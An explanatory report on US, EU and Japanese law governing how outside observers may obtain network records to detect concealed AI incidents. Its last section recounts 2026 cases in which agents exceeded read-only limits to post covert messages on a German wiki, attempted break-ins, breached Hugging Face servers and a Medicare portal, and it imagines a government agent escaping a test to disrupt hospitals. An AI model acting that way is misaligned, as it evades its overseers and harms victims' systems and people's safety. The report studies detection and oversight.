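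The firm should therefore report the attack on 30 May itself and ask the police to freeze the provider's records first. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities send a preservation order directly to a provider's representative or establishment in another participating member state, which is quicker than first asking the authorities there for help. Once someone identifies the family, it can also help by asking its provider for a copy of its own data under the GDPR. Disclosure law determines whether the provider may volunteer anything to outsiders.

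The volunteers can search their own records immediately. If the hijacked router also scanned random addresses in March, their telescope may have logged the scans. The erasure rule for providers doesn't cover that log, so they can still search it on 30 May if they set a retention period long enough to allow for incidents discovered late.

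## Who may give traffic records to an outside observer?

The five volunteers can't demand an internet provider's records, but the provider might be willing to share some. Whether it may do so depends on where it operates, what the records contain and who is asking. Under American law, a company can often give a stranger records that it may not voluntarily give to the police.

### The Stored Communications Act

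Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages and records that people leave with communications companies. It covers electronic communication services, such as phone companies and email hosts, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. *Key Issues in Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) Litigation* (Bosset and Lepow, 2020) notes that one company can be both, depending on the service.

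A business that stores its own records usually provides neither an electronic communication service nor a remote computing service under the Stored Communications Act. In 2005 a federal court held that the airline JetBlue wasn't a remote computing service, in a case about passenger data it had passed to an outside company. Most victims of a break-in aren't such providers either, so the Act doesn't stop them from showing their server logs to the volunteers.

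The disclosure rules also apply only to services offered "to the public". As Burstein explains, they probably don't cover a company that gives its employees internet access for work. They may cover a university's open Wi-Fi but not its staff and student network.

Section 2702, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, sets different rules for content than for other customer records.

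| What the provider holds | May it give this to a private person? | May it give this to a government body? |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of messages or files | No, unless an exception applies, such as the consent of a sender or recipient | No, without legal process such as a warrant, or an exception |
| Other records about a customer | Yes | No, without legal process or an exception, such as the customer's consent or an emergency |

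Section 2702(c)(6), in FindLaw's copy, allows a provider to disclose traffic records "to any person other than a governmental entity". The provider doesn't need the customer's consent or a good reason. If it wrongly discloses the content of communications, the customer can sue for at least $1,000.

An American provider could therefore tell the volunteers which addresses a hijacked router contacted, and a hosting company could tell them who rented a suspicious server, but neither could hand over a customer's emails or files.

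However, section 2702(c)(6) lifts only the Stored Communications Act's prohibition. A separate federal law generally bars cable companies, which connect many American homes to the internet, from disclosing identifiable subscriber information without consent or a court order. Maine requires internet providers to get customers' express consent before disclosing their personal information, including IP addresses.

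The asymmetry made more sense when governments were the main organisations able to analyse such records, but Burstein observed in 2008 that private companies already rivalled them. Private recipients can also pass records to the government, because the Act restricts providers and not the people who receive records from them. The volunteers, for example, could give the police what they had learned.

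An AI company may also be a provider if it stores or processes its customers' conversations. The Act could then prevent it from publishing a customer's instructions to an agent, though this is less clear if the company is also allowed to use them for its own purposes, such as training. But the company cannot use the Act to justify concealing what its own agents did in an internal test, because the test involves no customer's communications.

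### Public universities and open datasets

OpenJurist's *18 USC 2711* defines a "governmental entity" as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a political subdivision of a state. Burstein thinks this could include public universities, since the term isn't limited to law enforcement. On that reading, an internet provider could send its flow records to a professor at Stanford, which is private, but not to one at Berkeley, which is public.

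Treating a public university such as Berkeley as a government body is hard to justify as policy, because its professors have no police powers. A court might decide that a university isn't a "department or agency", but a provider has little reason to become the test case.

The Berkeley professor could still study her own university's network if the officials in charge agreed, because the Act hardly restricts how an organisation uses records it collected itself. She could also ask an outside provider for totals that don't relate to any customer, such as the number of connections to each port. It is less certain that the provider could give her records with scrambled addresses, since someone may be able to reverse the scrambling.

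A provider that posts customer records on a public website faces the same difficulty, because government employees can download them. The provider could argue that it didn't "knowingly" give anything to a government body, but Burstein doubts that researchers and their institutions would want to rely on this argument. A registration page that excludes government staff would reduce the risk, but it would also exclude researchers at public universities.

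The Act doesn't forbid the owner of an ordinary network telescope or honeypot to publish its logs, because they aren't records about customers. It also doesn't forbid the volunteers to publish records they obtain from a provider. But if the provider knew they planned to publish, it might seem to be publishing through them, so a careful provider would make them promise to keep the raw records private.

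### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles to sharing information about attacks. It is often called CISA 2015, but it is distinct from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also called CISA. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows any "non-Federal entity" to share a "cyber threat indicator" with another such entity or with the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Non-Federal entities include private people, nonprofit groups and state bodies, so the volunteers and the Berkeley professor would both qualify.

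The permission is narrower than it first appears because of two other definitions in the U.S. Code:

- **Cyber threat indicator.** This is information necessary to describe or identify such things as hostile scanning, a method of breaking in, or the remote control of a hijacked machine. A provider could share the records of a router attacking a firm, but not the traffic of 20,000 uninvolved customers.
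- **Cybersecurity purpose.** The purpose must be to protect a computer system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. Warning other victims clearly counts. Embarrassing an AI company doesn't, although the same records might serve for both.

A break-in by an AI agent seems to fit the definition of a threat, which refers to an "action" and doesn't require a human attacker. An agent that only broke a website's consumer terms of service would not count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the current definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to update them.

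Before sharing an indicator, the provider must remove any information that isn't directly related to the threat and that it knows identifies a specific person. The volunteers must keep the information secure and obey any lawful restriction the provider sets, which could include a ban on publication. The Act doesn't give anyone a right to receive information.

In return, companies that follow the rules get protection from lawsuits. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire at the End* (2025) adds that the Act limits the government's use of shared information for regulatory enforcement. Such information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. These protections encourage companies to share information with the government, but they can also keep it from the public. If an AI company sent the government indicators from an attack by its own agent,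 a journalist probably couldn't obtain them with a freedom-of-information request. The Act still allows other lawful disclosures and preserves federal whistleblower protections.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). After another short lapse, Congress renewed it on 3 February, this time retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a further extension to 11 December 2026.

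The Act therefore remains in force until that date. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* that a stopgap bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again. A longer renewal is less certain. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech.

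If the 2015 Act lapsed again, a provider could still give non-content records to the volunteers under section 2702(c)(6), but it would lose the Act's protection from lawsuits, and the Berkeley professor would lose her clearest route to a provider's attack records. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel says he hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. His members already exchange information routinely, so their experience may not show how a provider would respond to five strangers.

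### Sharing in the European Union

Under the GDPR, a business needs a legal basis to share its server log with either a volunteer or a ministry, whereas US law treats private and government recipients differently. The business can often rely on legitimate interests, particularly if it sends only the lines that show the attack and its privacy notice mentions such recipients. The volunteers need their own legal basis to process what they receive.

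In 2017 the CJEU held that EU data protection law allows disclosure of personal data for a legitimate interest, such as bringing a lawsuit, but doesn't require it. Any duty to disclose would have to come from national law. The case began in Riga, where a taxi passenger opened a door into a passing trolleybus and the trolleybus company wanted to sue him. The police gave the company his name but withheld his address and identity number.

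Internet providers have much less freedom than other businesses to share traffic records, because the ePrivacy Directive limits who may access them and does not include outsiders. A provider can't avoid those limits by citing a legitimate interest under the GDPR. However, the CJEU has let countries require providers to identify customers to copyright owners who want to sue. Without such a law, a provider can give an outside observer only anonymous information or records that the users concerned have agreed to let it share.

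The NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets security duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and telecommunications. Article 29 requires member states to ensure that these organisations can voluntarily share information on threats, vulnerabilities and signs of a break-in. They share it within communities that can include their suppliers and, "where relevant", organisations outside the directive's scope. A community could therefore admit an outside observer, but it doesn't have to.

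Unlike the American Act, NIS2 doesn't override privacy law. Its recitals recognise that sharing may involve IP addresses and that legitimate interests can justify this, but telecommunications providers must still obey the ePrivacy Directive. The volunteers can also report a threat to a national CSIRT under Article 30. The CSIRT might then investigate, but NIS2 doesn't entitle the volunteers to see its findings.

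### The American rule on bulk data

Since April 2025, a US Department of Justice rule has also restricted certain transfers of sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies with specified ties to those countries.

The rule lists IP addresses as identifiers, but it covers them only when a dataset links them to other listed identifiers, such as email addresses or a device's hardware address, and includes more than 100,000 Americans within a year. It excludes network identifiers that are linked only to each other to provide a network service. Flow records are harder to classify, because each one links two IP addresses but a researcher isn't providing a network service.

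The American rule covers bulk data even if it is anonymised or encrypted, so scrambling the addresses doesn't exempt a log. A university could therefore hold a log that, under the GDPR's relative test, isn't personal data in the university's hands but still counts towards the American threshold.

The rule targets commercial dealings. A security company that licensed such a dataset to a Chinese customer would break it. A company that sold the data to a French customer would have to forbid resale to the listed countries. The volunteers could probably give their telescope log to a researcher in Beijing for free, or post it openly, without breaking the rule. Paying a contractor in one of these countries to analyse linked records would be riskier, since the rule also restricts employment and vendor agreements.

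### When the operator simply doesn't want to share

Operators also refuse requests that the law would allow. Their contracts may promise customers confidentiality, and breaking a published privacy policy can lead to lawsuits or regulatory action. Burstein describes university officials who would weigh the anger of students and staff and want to know how a project serves the university, as well as whether it is legal.

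Traffic records are also worth money. Team Cymru, an American security company, obtains flow records from internet providers and sells access to what it learns from them. A provider with such an arrangement may see no reason to give volunteers the same records for free.

| What the volunteers want | American law | EU law | Why the operator might still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines from a victim's server log | Generally allowed | Usually allowed if limited to the attack | Embarrassment about the break-in |
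| An internet provider's flow records for one customer | Often allowed, but cable companies generally need consent | Generally forbidden without the users' consent or a national exception | Customers' trust; the records' commercial value |
| The name of a hosting company's customer | Usually allowed | Possible under legitimate interests, if the case is strong | Fear of losing the customer |
| Files on that customer's server | Forbidden without consent or another exception | Generally needs the customer's permission or legal authority | Contract |

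If an operator says it isn't allowed to share something, the volunteers should ask which law or contract forbids it. They can't negotiate an exception to a law, but they may be able to satisfy a contract by getting the customer's permission or signing a confidentiality agreement.

An outside observer can also ask an internet provider a question about its records instead of asking for the records. For example, the observer could give the provider the address of a server used in a break-in and ask how many of its customers' connections had contacted that server in March. If the provider's security staff may lawfully search the company's records, they could reply with a number that identifies nobody and warn the affected customers themselves.

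## Do emergency exceptions exist, and whom do they cover?

In an emergency, some people may do things that wiretap and disclosure laws otherwise forbid. A provider may show the police a customer's emails without a warrant if it believes a life is in danger, and certain officers may start recording traffic before a judge approves it. Most of these rules apply only to governments and communications providers. The two main ones that anyone can invoke are the GDPR's legal basis for protecting someone's life and the general criminal defence of necessity, but few independent observers could meet their conditions.

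### Disclosure, interception and intruders in American law

| Rule | What must be happening | Who may act | Time limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure, section 2702 | Danger of death or serious physical injury that requires disclosure without delay | A provider, to an American government body | No time limit and no judge; a yearly report to Congress |
| Emergency interception, section 2518(7) | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, or a conspiracy that threatens national security or is typical of organised crime | Specially designated officers | Application to a judge within 48 hours |
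| Emergency pen register, section 3125 | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, organised crime, an immediate threat to national security, or an ongoing attack on a computer | Specially designated officers | A court order within 48 hours |
| Computer-trespasser rule, section 2511(2)(i) | An intruder is using a computer without authorisation | Someone acting for the government, with the owner's permission | No time limit and no judge |

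Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), a provider may disclose messages and records relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that disclosure can't wait, but it may also refuse. The original 2001 rule required a reasonable belief that the danger was immediate. Congress relaxed both requirements in 2002 and 2006, which makes an honest mistake easier to excuse.

A provider may disclose information under this rule only to an American government body. If it learned that an AI agent was interfering with a hospital's equipment, it could send the agent's messages to the FBI but not to the five volunteers. It could give the volunteers non-content records even without an emergency. The yearly report to Congress counts only the accounts disclosed to the Justice Department, so it leaves out disclosures to a county sheriff.

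In an emergency, an officer may record content first and apply to a judge afterwards. According to the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, either one of the three most senior Justice Department officials or a state or local chief prosecutor acting under a state statute must have designated the officer. If the judge refuses the application, the law treats the recording as an illegal interception, and the person named in the application receives notice of it.

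The officer also needs grounds that could support an ordinary wiretap order, including probable cause that an "individual" is committing a listed offence. An AI agent isn't an individual, so the officer would have to suspect a person behind it. Of the three triggers, danger to life fits a single agent acting against its developer's wishes better than the other two, which require "conspiratorial activities".

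The pen register rule comes closest to covering an AI break-in. FindLaw's copy of the rule lists an ongoing attack on a protected computer as an emergency, but only if the attack is a crime that carries a maximum sentence of more than one year. Deliberately damaging a company's systems can qualify. The basic offence of accessing a computer and obtaining information usually doesn't, because its maximum is normally one year. The court must issue its order within 48 hours, whereas for an interception the officer only has to apply within that time. An officer who knowingly fails to apply for the order breaks the law.

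The computer-trespasser rule lets the owner of a computer invite investigators to watch an intruder at once, even without an emergency. Under the U.S. Code, the investigators must be conducting a lawful investigation, have reasonable grounds to think the intruder's messages are relevant, and avoid capturing anyone else's. They must also act "under color of law". According to an older U.S. Department of Justice manual, this depends on whether they act at the government's direction, not on who employs them. The volunteers might therefore be covered if the FBI directed them to make a recording, but not if they made one themselves and offered it to the FBI.

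A company under attack can usually consent to the recording as a party to the intruder's messages, so the volunteers often won't need the trespasser rule. The rule matters more when an intruder uses a machine as a relay. If an AI agent sends stolen files through a family's hijacked router, the family isn't a party to those messages. Under the trespasser rule, the family could let the police record them, but it couldn't let the volunteers do so. The U.S. Code's definition of a trespasser also excludes people the owner knows have an existing contract for access, so a cloud company might be unable to use the rule against a customer's agent.

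The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no emergency exception for private people, but it exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by American government agencies.

### State powers in the European Union

EU emergency rules also require providers to give information to the authorities. The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to report promptly any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a provider normally has ten days to answer an order for data, but only eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life or to infrastructure on which lives depend.

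National-security orders are much broader, since they can require the retention of everyone's traffic data. A court or independent body must be able to review them, but governments can keep renewing them. Berthélémy and Lund report that this supposedly exceptional retention has become permanent in practice in Denmark and France.

Governments also benefit from a broader exclusion. Recital 16 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, leaves national-security activities outside the regulation. The CJEU interprets this exclusion narrowly, and volunteers aren't exempt just because they are investigating a national-security threat.

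Article 11 of the NIS2 Directive allows national CSIRTs to scan certain organisations' publicly accessible systems even when there is no emergency. It covers organisations that the directive classes as essential or important, which can include hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. The scans are meant to find vulnerable or badly configured systems so that the CSIRT can tell their owners. They must be "non-intrusive" and must not harm the organisation's services. The directive doesn't define "non-intrusive", but the term presumably allows a CSIRT to read the greeting a server sends to anyone who connects, and rules out guessing the server's password.

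Censys and other private scanners already do much of this scanning without a special power, so the power mainly gives a CSIRT legal certainty. Its scans could reveal that a hospital had left a server exposed, but not that an AI agent had broken in or who was running the agent. An AI developer isn't automatically subject to these scans, because AI development isn't one of the sectors the directive lists.

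### Japan's password tests and active cyber defence

Japan has given its authorities much more intrusive powers. A 2018 amendment to the law governing the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research body, allowed it to try easily guessed passwords on routers, webcams and other devices. Logging in with a guessed password would normally be a crime, so the amendment exempted NICT's logins.

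The resulting project, NOTICE, began in February 2019 and covered about 200 million Japanese addresses. When a password worked, NICT told the internet provider, which warned the customer. The communications ministry had to approve NICT's plan. The original permission ran until March 2024, and parliament later let the work continue. A university researcher who tried the same passwords without permission would still commit an offence.

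In May 2025 Japan adopted its active cyber defence legislation, which takes effect in stages until 2027. It lets the government collect communications data to investigate serious attacks on important computers. In some cases the government can do this without the consent of the people communicating, particularly for traffic that passes through Japan between two foreign countries. Software must automatically select technical data such as IP addresses and commands, and officials may not examine the substance of messages.

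Another part lets specially appointed police officers enter servers used in an attack and disable them. The Self-Defense Forces can do so in especially serious cases. An independent commission must normally approve these operations beforehand, but the police may act first and notify it afterwards if waiting would be too dangerous.

These powers could be very useful against an AI agent attacking power stations through hijacked machines. But an independent observer can't use them or make the government use them. The legislation also creates a council where the government and companies share information about threats, and its members have a duty of secrecy. An observer who joined might learn more about an incident but be unable to publish it.

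### Protecting someone's life under the GDPR

Emergency rules tend to cover only states and providers, and Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR is the clearest counterexample. It allows any controller to use personal data when necessary to protect the vital interests of the person concerned or someone else. The controller needs no official status or prior approval, and the article sets no fixed time limit.

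The conditions are narrow, however. Under Recital 46, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a controller may in principle use one person's data to protect another only if the processing "cannot be manifestly based on another legal basis". The recital's examples include monitoring epidemics and responding to natural or man-made disasters. *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that the article protects life, physical integrity and the basic conditions of existence, but not financial interests. The use of the data must also be indispensable in the individual case.

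The British data protection regulator, the ICO, advises in *Vital interests* that the vital interests basis is less likely to suit large-scale processing, though humanitarian disasters may be different. In *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that a social network can't in principle use this basis to justify collecting data about its users from other websites. The court objected to a commercial company invoking the protection of life in an abstract and preventive way.

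Suppose the volunteers' telescope shows that an AI agent has taken over several home routers, and a hospital confirms that the same routers are disrupting its patient monitors. To rely on vital interests when they send the addresses to the internet provider, the volunteers would have to show three things:

1. People's lives or physical safety were at risk, not just the hospital's finances.
2. The provider needed these particular addresses to stop the attack.
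3. No other legal basis clearly applied.

The third is awkward because the volunteers could normally rely on their legitimate interest in network security, so vital interests would add little here. Vital interests would also be a poor justification for running the telescope at all, since recording strangers' packets for months in case of a disaster is abstract and preventive too.

A separate rule applies if the data reveals something about a patient's health. Controllers can use such data to protect a life only if the patient is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An unconscious patient meets this condition, but a patient doesn't meet it merely because nobody has tried to call them.

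The GDPR has similar exceptions for sending data abroad. One protects vital interests when the person concerned can't consent, as when rescuers share information about missing people after an earthquake. Another covers important reasons of public interest, and private bodies can use it too. But EU law or the sender's national law must recognise the interest, so a foreign government's request isn't enough. A third covers occasional transfers that are necessary for a legal claim. The volunteers could use it to send a few lines of a log to an American lawyer for a particular claim, but not the whole log in case somebody sues later.

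Even a valid legal basis under the GDPR gives nobody permission to hack a server or tap a line.

### What a necessity defence would require

The defence of necessity can excuse or justify a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Unlike the NIS2 power or the Japanese laws, it doesn't give permission in advance. The volunteers would have to persuade a court after they had acted, and the police might already have seized their equipment by then.

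In the United States, no federal statute provides a general necessity defence, and in 2001 the Supreme Court questioned whether federal courts may recognise one without a statute. Courts that have considered the defence usually ask whether the defendants:

1. faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one;
2. acted to prevent imminent harm;
3. reasonably expected their conduct to prevent that harm directly;
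4. had no legal alternative.

The third requirement is the hardest for most observers, because recording an attack doesn't stop it. If the volunteers logged into a hijacked server and shut down an agent about to disable patient monitors, they could at least argue that they had prevented the harm themselves. If they instead collected evidence for a newspaper, the harm would end only if the story made somebody else act. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected the necessity defence for people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity can't excuse breaking one law to protest against a different law or policy.

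British courts are also strict. David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997 and said he was exposing wrongdoing that endangered the public. In 2001 the Court of Appeal accepted that necessity might sometimes protect a person who disclosed secrets to avoid imminent death or serious injury, but Shayler couldn't identify a specific threat of that kind. An observer with only a general fear of a dangerous AI system would have the same problem.

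German law is more promising. Section 34 of the Criminal Code protects a person who averts a present danger to life, liberty, property or another legal interest, if there is no other way to avert it. The interest they protect must substantially outweigh the one they harm, and their act must be an appropriate means. In 2018 a higher regional court in Naumburg upheld the acquittal of animal-welfare activists who had entered a pig farm at night and filmed illegal conditions. Experience had shown that the authorities wouldn't act on a complaint without such evidence. Later that year a court in Stuttgart rejected the defence for activists who had entered a turkey farm.

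The Naumburg case is probably the best precedent for an observer, because the activists collected evidence and left it to the authorities to end the danger. The volunteers would still need a specific and continuing danger, good reason to think that reporting it would be useless, and no milder way to get the evidence. Honeypots and victims' logs are milder ways. The volunteers' case is also much weaker because recording all traffic on a link would interfere with 20,000 people's communications, while the activists interfered with the rights of one farm's owner.

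### Emergency research and disease surveillance

Since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed some emergency studies on people who can't consent in time, such as patients in cardiac arrest. Their condition must be life-threatening, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. A review board must approve the study in advance, with the agreement of a doctor who isn't otherwise involved. The researchers must also consult the community where the study will take place and announce their plans publicly.

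Private hospitals and companies can use this exception, so not every emergency rule in medicine is limited to the state. But the exception fits traffic recording badly because the provider's 20,000 customers are conscious, most of them would get no direct benefit from the recording, and a public announcement would warn the company under suspicion.

Public-health surveillance is a closer comparison. The Common Rule excludes it from the definition of research, so a health department can investigate an outbreak without treating the work as a human-subjects study. The exclusion applies only if a public health authority conducts, requests, orders or authorises the work. Such an authority is a government body responsible for public health or someone acting on its behalf, and the American trespasser rule has much the same limit. The Common Rule also excludes journalism, which anyone can practise.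 Neither exclusion affects wiretap or hacking law.

In early 2020, researchers running the Seattle Flu Study had a large collection of nasal swabs and suspected that the new coronavirus was spreading undetected. Officials wouldn't let them test the swabs for it, because the participants had agreed to flu research and the laboratory wasn't certified to give patients results. In late February the researchers tested some anyway and found the virus in a local teenager who hadn't recently travelled. Officials later told them to stop.

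The delay may have deprived Seattle of valuable time, which is a good argument for letting outsiders respond to urgent threats. But the researchers had collected the swabs with consent and were using them for a new purpose. Testing them was closer to searching an existing network telescope log for signs of an AI agent than to tapping a new line.

International health law also provides for cases where a government hides an outbreak. After China concealed early cases of SARS, countries revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. The World Health Organization may now consider reports from unofficial sources and ask the government to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. The analogy with AI incidents is weakest here, because no treaty gives an international body the same role for AI incidents. The regulations also give no exemption from national law to people who send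 in reports, so an observer would still have to collect the evidence legally.

### When the responsible government is hiding the incident

Suppose a government agency's experimental AI agent escapes from a test, hijacks home routers and starts disrupting hospitals. The agency knows this but publicly blames criminals. The volunteers have seen the agent's scans in their telescope and suspect the agency. The table shows what each party could invoke if this happened in the United States or in the EU.

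| Party | What it could invoke | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The government hiding the incident | US: emergency interception and pen registers. EU: national-security retention orders | Later review, usually based on the government's own account |
| A US state prosecutor | Emergency interception and pen registers, if state law provides for them | Federal claims of secrecy |
| A US internet provider | Emergency disclosure of content to a government body of its choice | It must believe in good faith that lives are in danger |
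| A national CSIRT in the EU | Non-intrusive scanning of hospitals | It may answer to the government that is hiding the incident |
| A hospital | Vital interests, to share data needed to protect patients | It may believe the official story |
| The volunteers | EU: vital interests, for urgent warnings. Both: perhaps necessity, if prosecuted | They must prove a specific danger and the lack of a legal alternative |

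The government hiding the incident has the strongest powers and could use them against the volunteers. If the volunteers published their suspicions, officials might call the leak an immediate threat to national security and start tracing the volunteers' contacts with a pen register. A judge would have to issue an order within 48 hours, but for an ordinary pen register order, the judge mostly checks that a government lawyer has certified the information as relevant to a criminal investigation. The volunteers wouldn't be there to object.

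Dividing authority among governments offers some protection. American providers can make an emergency disclosure to a state's police instead of a federal agency. A state prosecutor can also designate officers for an emergency interception, although the Office of Justice Programs, part of the Justice Department, notes that states can't allow interception on weaker grounds than federal law does. In the EU, the volunteers could send their evidence to a CSIRT in another member state whose hospitals are also under attack, since that team would have its own reason to investigate.

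Official concealment also strengthens a necessity defence, because the volunteers could argue that reporting the attack to the government was pointless. But they could still legally warn the hospitals, give their telescope data to a journalist or ask a court to order disclosure. If the attack had already ended, they would have no present danger to avert, even if the government was still hiding information.

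The volunteers should first warn the hospitals and give them the routers' addresses to block. The hospitals can then record the attack on their own systems and share the evidence with the volunteers, subject to the usual protection for patients' data, so nobody has to break into a router or persuade a court that doing so was necessary.

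## How do these limits bear on detecting a concealed AI incident?

Three incidents in 2026, all caused by OpenAI's agents, suggest how much these limits matter. Independent researchers found the first on a public website. The victim noticed the second on its own servers. OpenAI found the third in its own records, weeks after it happened, and took about another month to tell the government concerned.

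### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that hardly anyone had edited in the past decade. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, AI agents working on a timed research task used it as a message board to share answers. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors, known in the press as the Nightingale collective, found the messages in late August and published their report on 4 September.

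*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers on how they found the agents' messages, which didn't require access to anyone's network. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of website an agent with only read access might be able to write on, and its suggestions included early wikis. One wiki, DseWiki, keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted in June.

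About half the agents used names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name, so the edits alone didn't prove whose agents they were. The wiki's practice of publishing visitors' IP addresses provided better evidence. Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also found visits by people at OpenAI. The timeline on collusion.wiki puts the first visit from an OpenAI-related address on 21 June, the day before the agents abruptly stopped. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited.

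This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the task might have ended on 22 June for unrelated reasons. The visits also can't show what OpenAI's managers knew. For that, Reuters relied on two insiders, who said officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company didn't say when it had found out.

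Reading the edits carried little legal risk, because the pages had no password. The researchers removed personal information from their copy and left out human contributions, except for moderators' deletions of agents' posts. This fits the GDPR's duty to minimise personal data, whether or not the GDPR applied to them.

The wiki seems to run on Austrian infrastructure, so its operator probably has to comply with the GDPR. Its public log lists every visitor's IP address, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's data minimisation principle because any internet provider that reads the log can identify its own customers. But if the operator had kept the log private, as most do, the public would not have had the best outside evidence that OpenAI knew. The log also exposes investigators, and the researchers warn readers that visiting the wiki will publish their IP addresses.

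The researchers would have committed a crime if they had broken into OpenAI's systems to read the agents' reasoning. American law allowed Microsoft to tell them who rented the Azure machines but didn't require it to, and generally barred Microsoft from handing over the customer's files.

Some of the public evidence was legally risky to follow up. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded agents' requests for FBI crime figures, including one user's access key. Anyone could read the page, but an observer who tried the key to see what it opened would be using someone else's credentials. That is probably unauthorised access, even if the key leads only to public statistics.

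### What other volunteers found

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, found more sites. He gave the published data to his own AI agent, which searched for the odd names and phrases that the wiki's agents reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. They couldn't link most of these sites to any company, and they had independent confirmation for only some of them. Few websites publish a visitor log like DseWiki's, so volunteers can often read the agents' messages but can't tell who ran the agents.

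*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of public record, the reports published by a security service that loads web addresses for its users. Agents had used the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly, and its reports included tens of thousands of their requests. The earliest clear examples date from 6 March, more than two months before the wiki messages, and weaker evidence goes back to November 2025.

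The reports also recorded three apparently unsuccessful attempts to break into public data services, including one run by an Australian government health institute. The researchers linked two of the attempts to the DseWiki agents by their targets, tactics and timing. But urlquery.net also allows private scans, which outsiders can't see, so the agents may have succeeded elsewhere.

### Hugging Face

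From 9 to 13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

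Hugging Face was in the strongest legal position an observer can have. It was examining its own servers, and as a party to the intruding agents' messages it could record them without anyone else's consent. It could also give investigators evidence of the attack, subject to the rules protecting its users' content. But it couldn't follow the agents into other people's systems. They had also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and Hugging Face would have needed permission to look for traces there, even though that customer was a victim too.

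The earliest warnings were inside OpenAI, where no outsider could see them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an internal software store as a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

OpenAI later let in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had a few days on site and investigated roughly the week of the breach, but not a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood Research explains that the researchers could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their account. They could still say whether they thought something important was missing, even without agreeing on a description with OpenAI. OpenAI's terms were therefore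 their main limit, and wiretap or hacking law hardly mattered. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to consider whether a tough investigation will lose them future access.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The last date comes from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

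| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, or earlier | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

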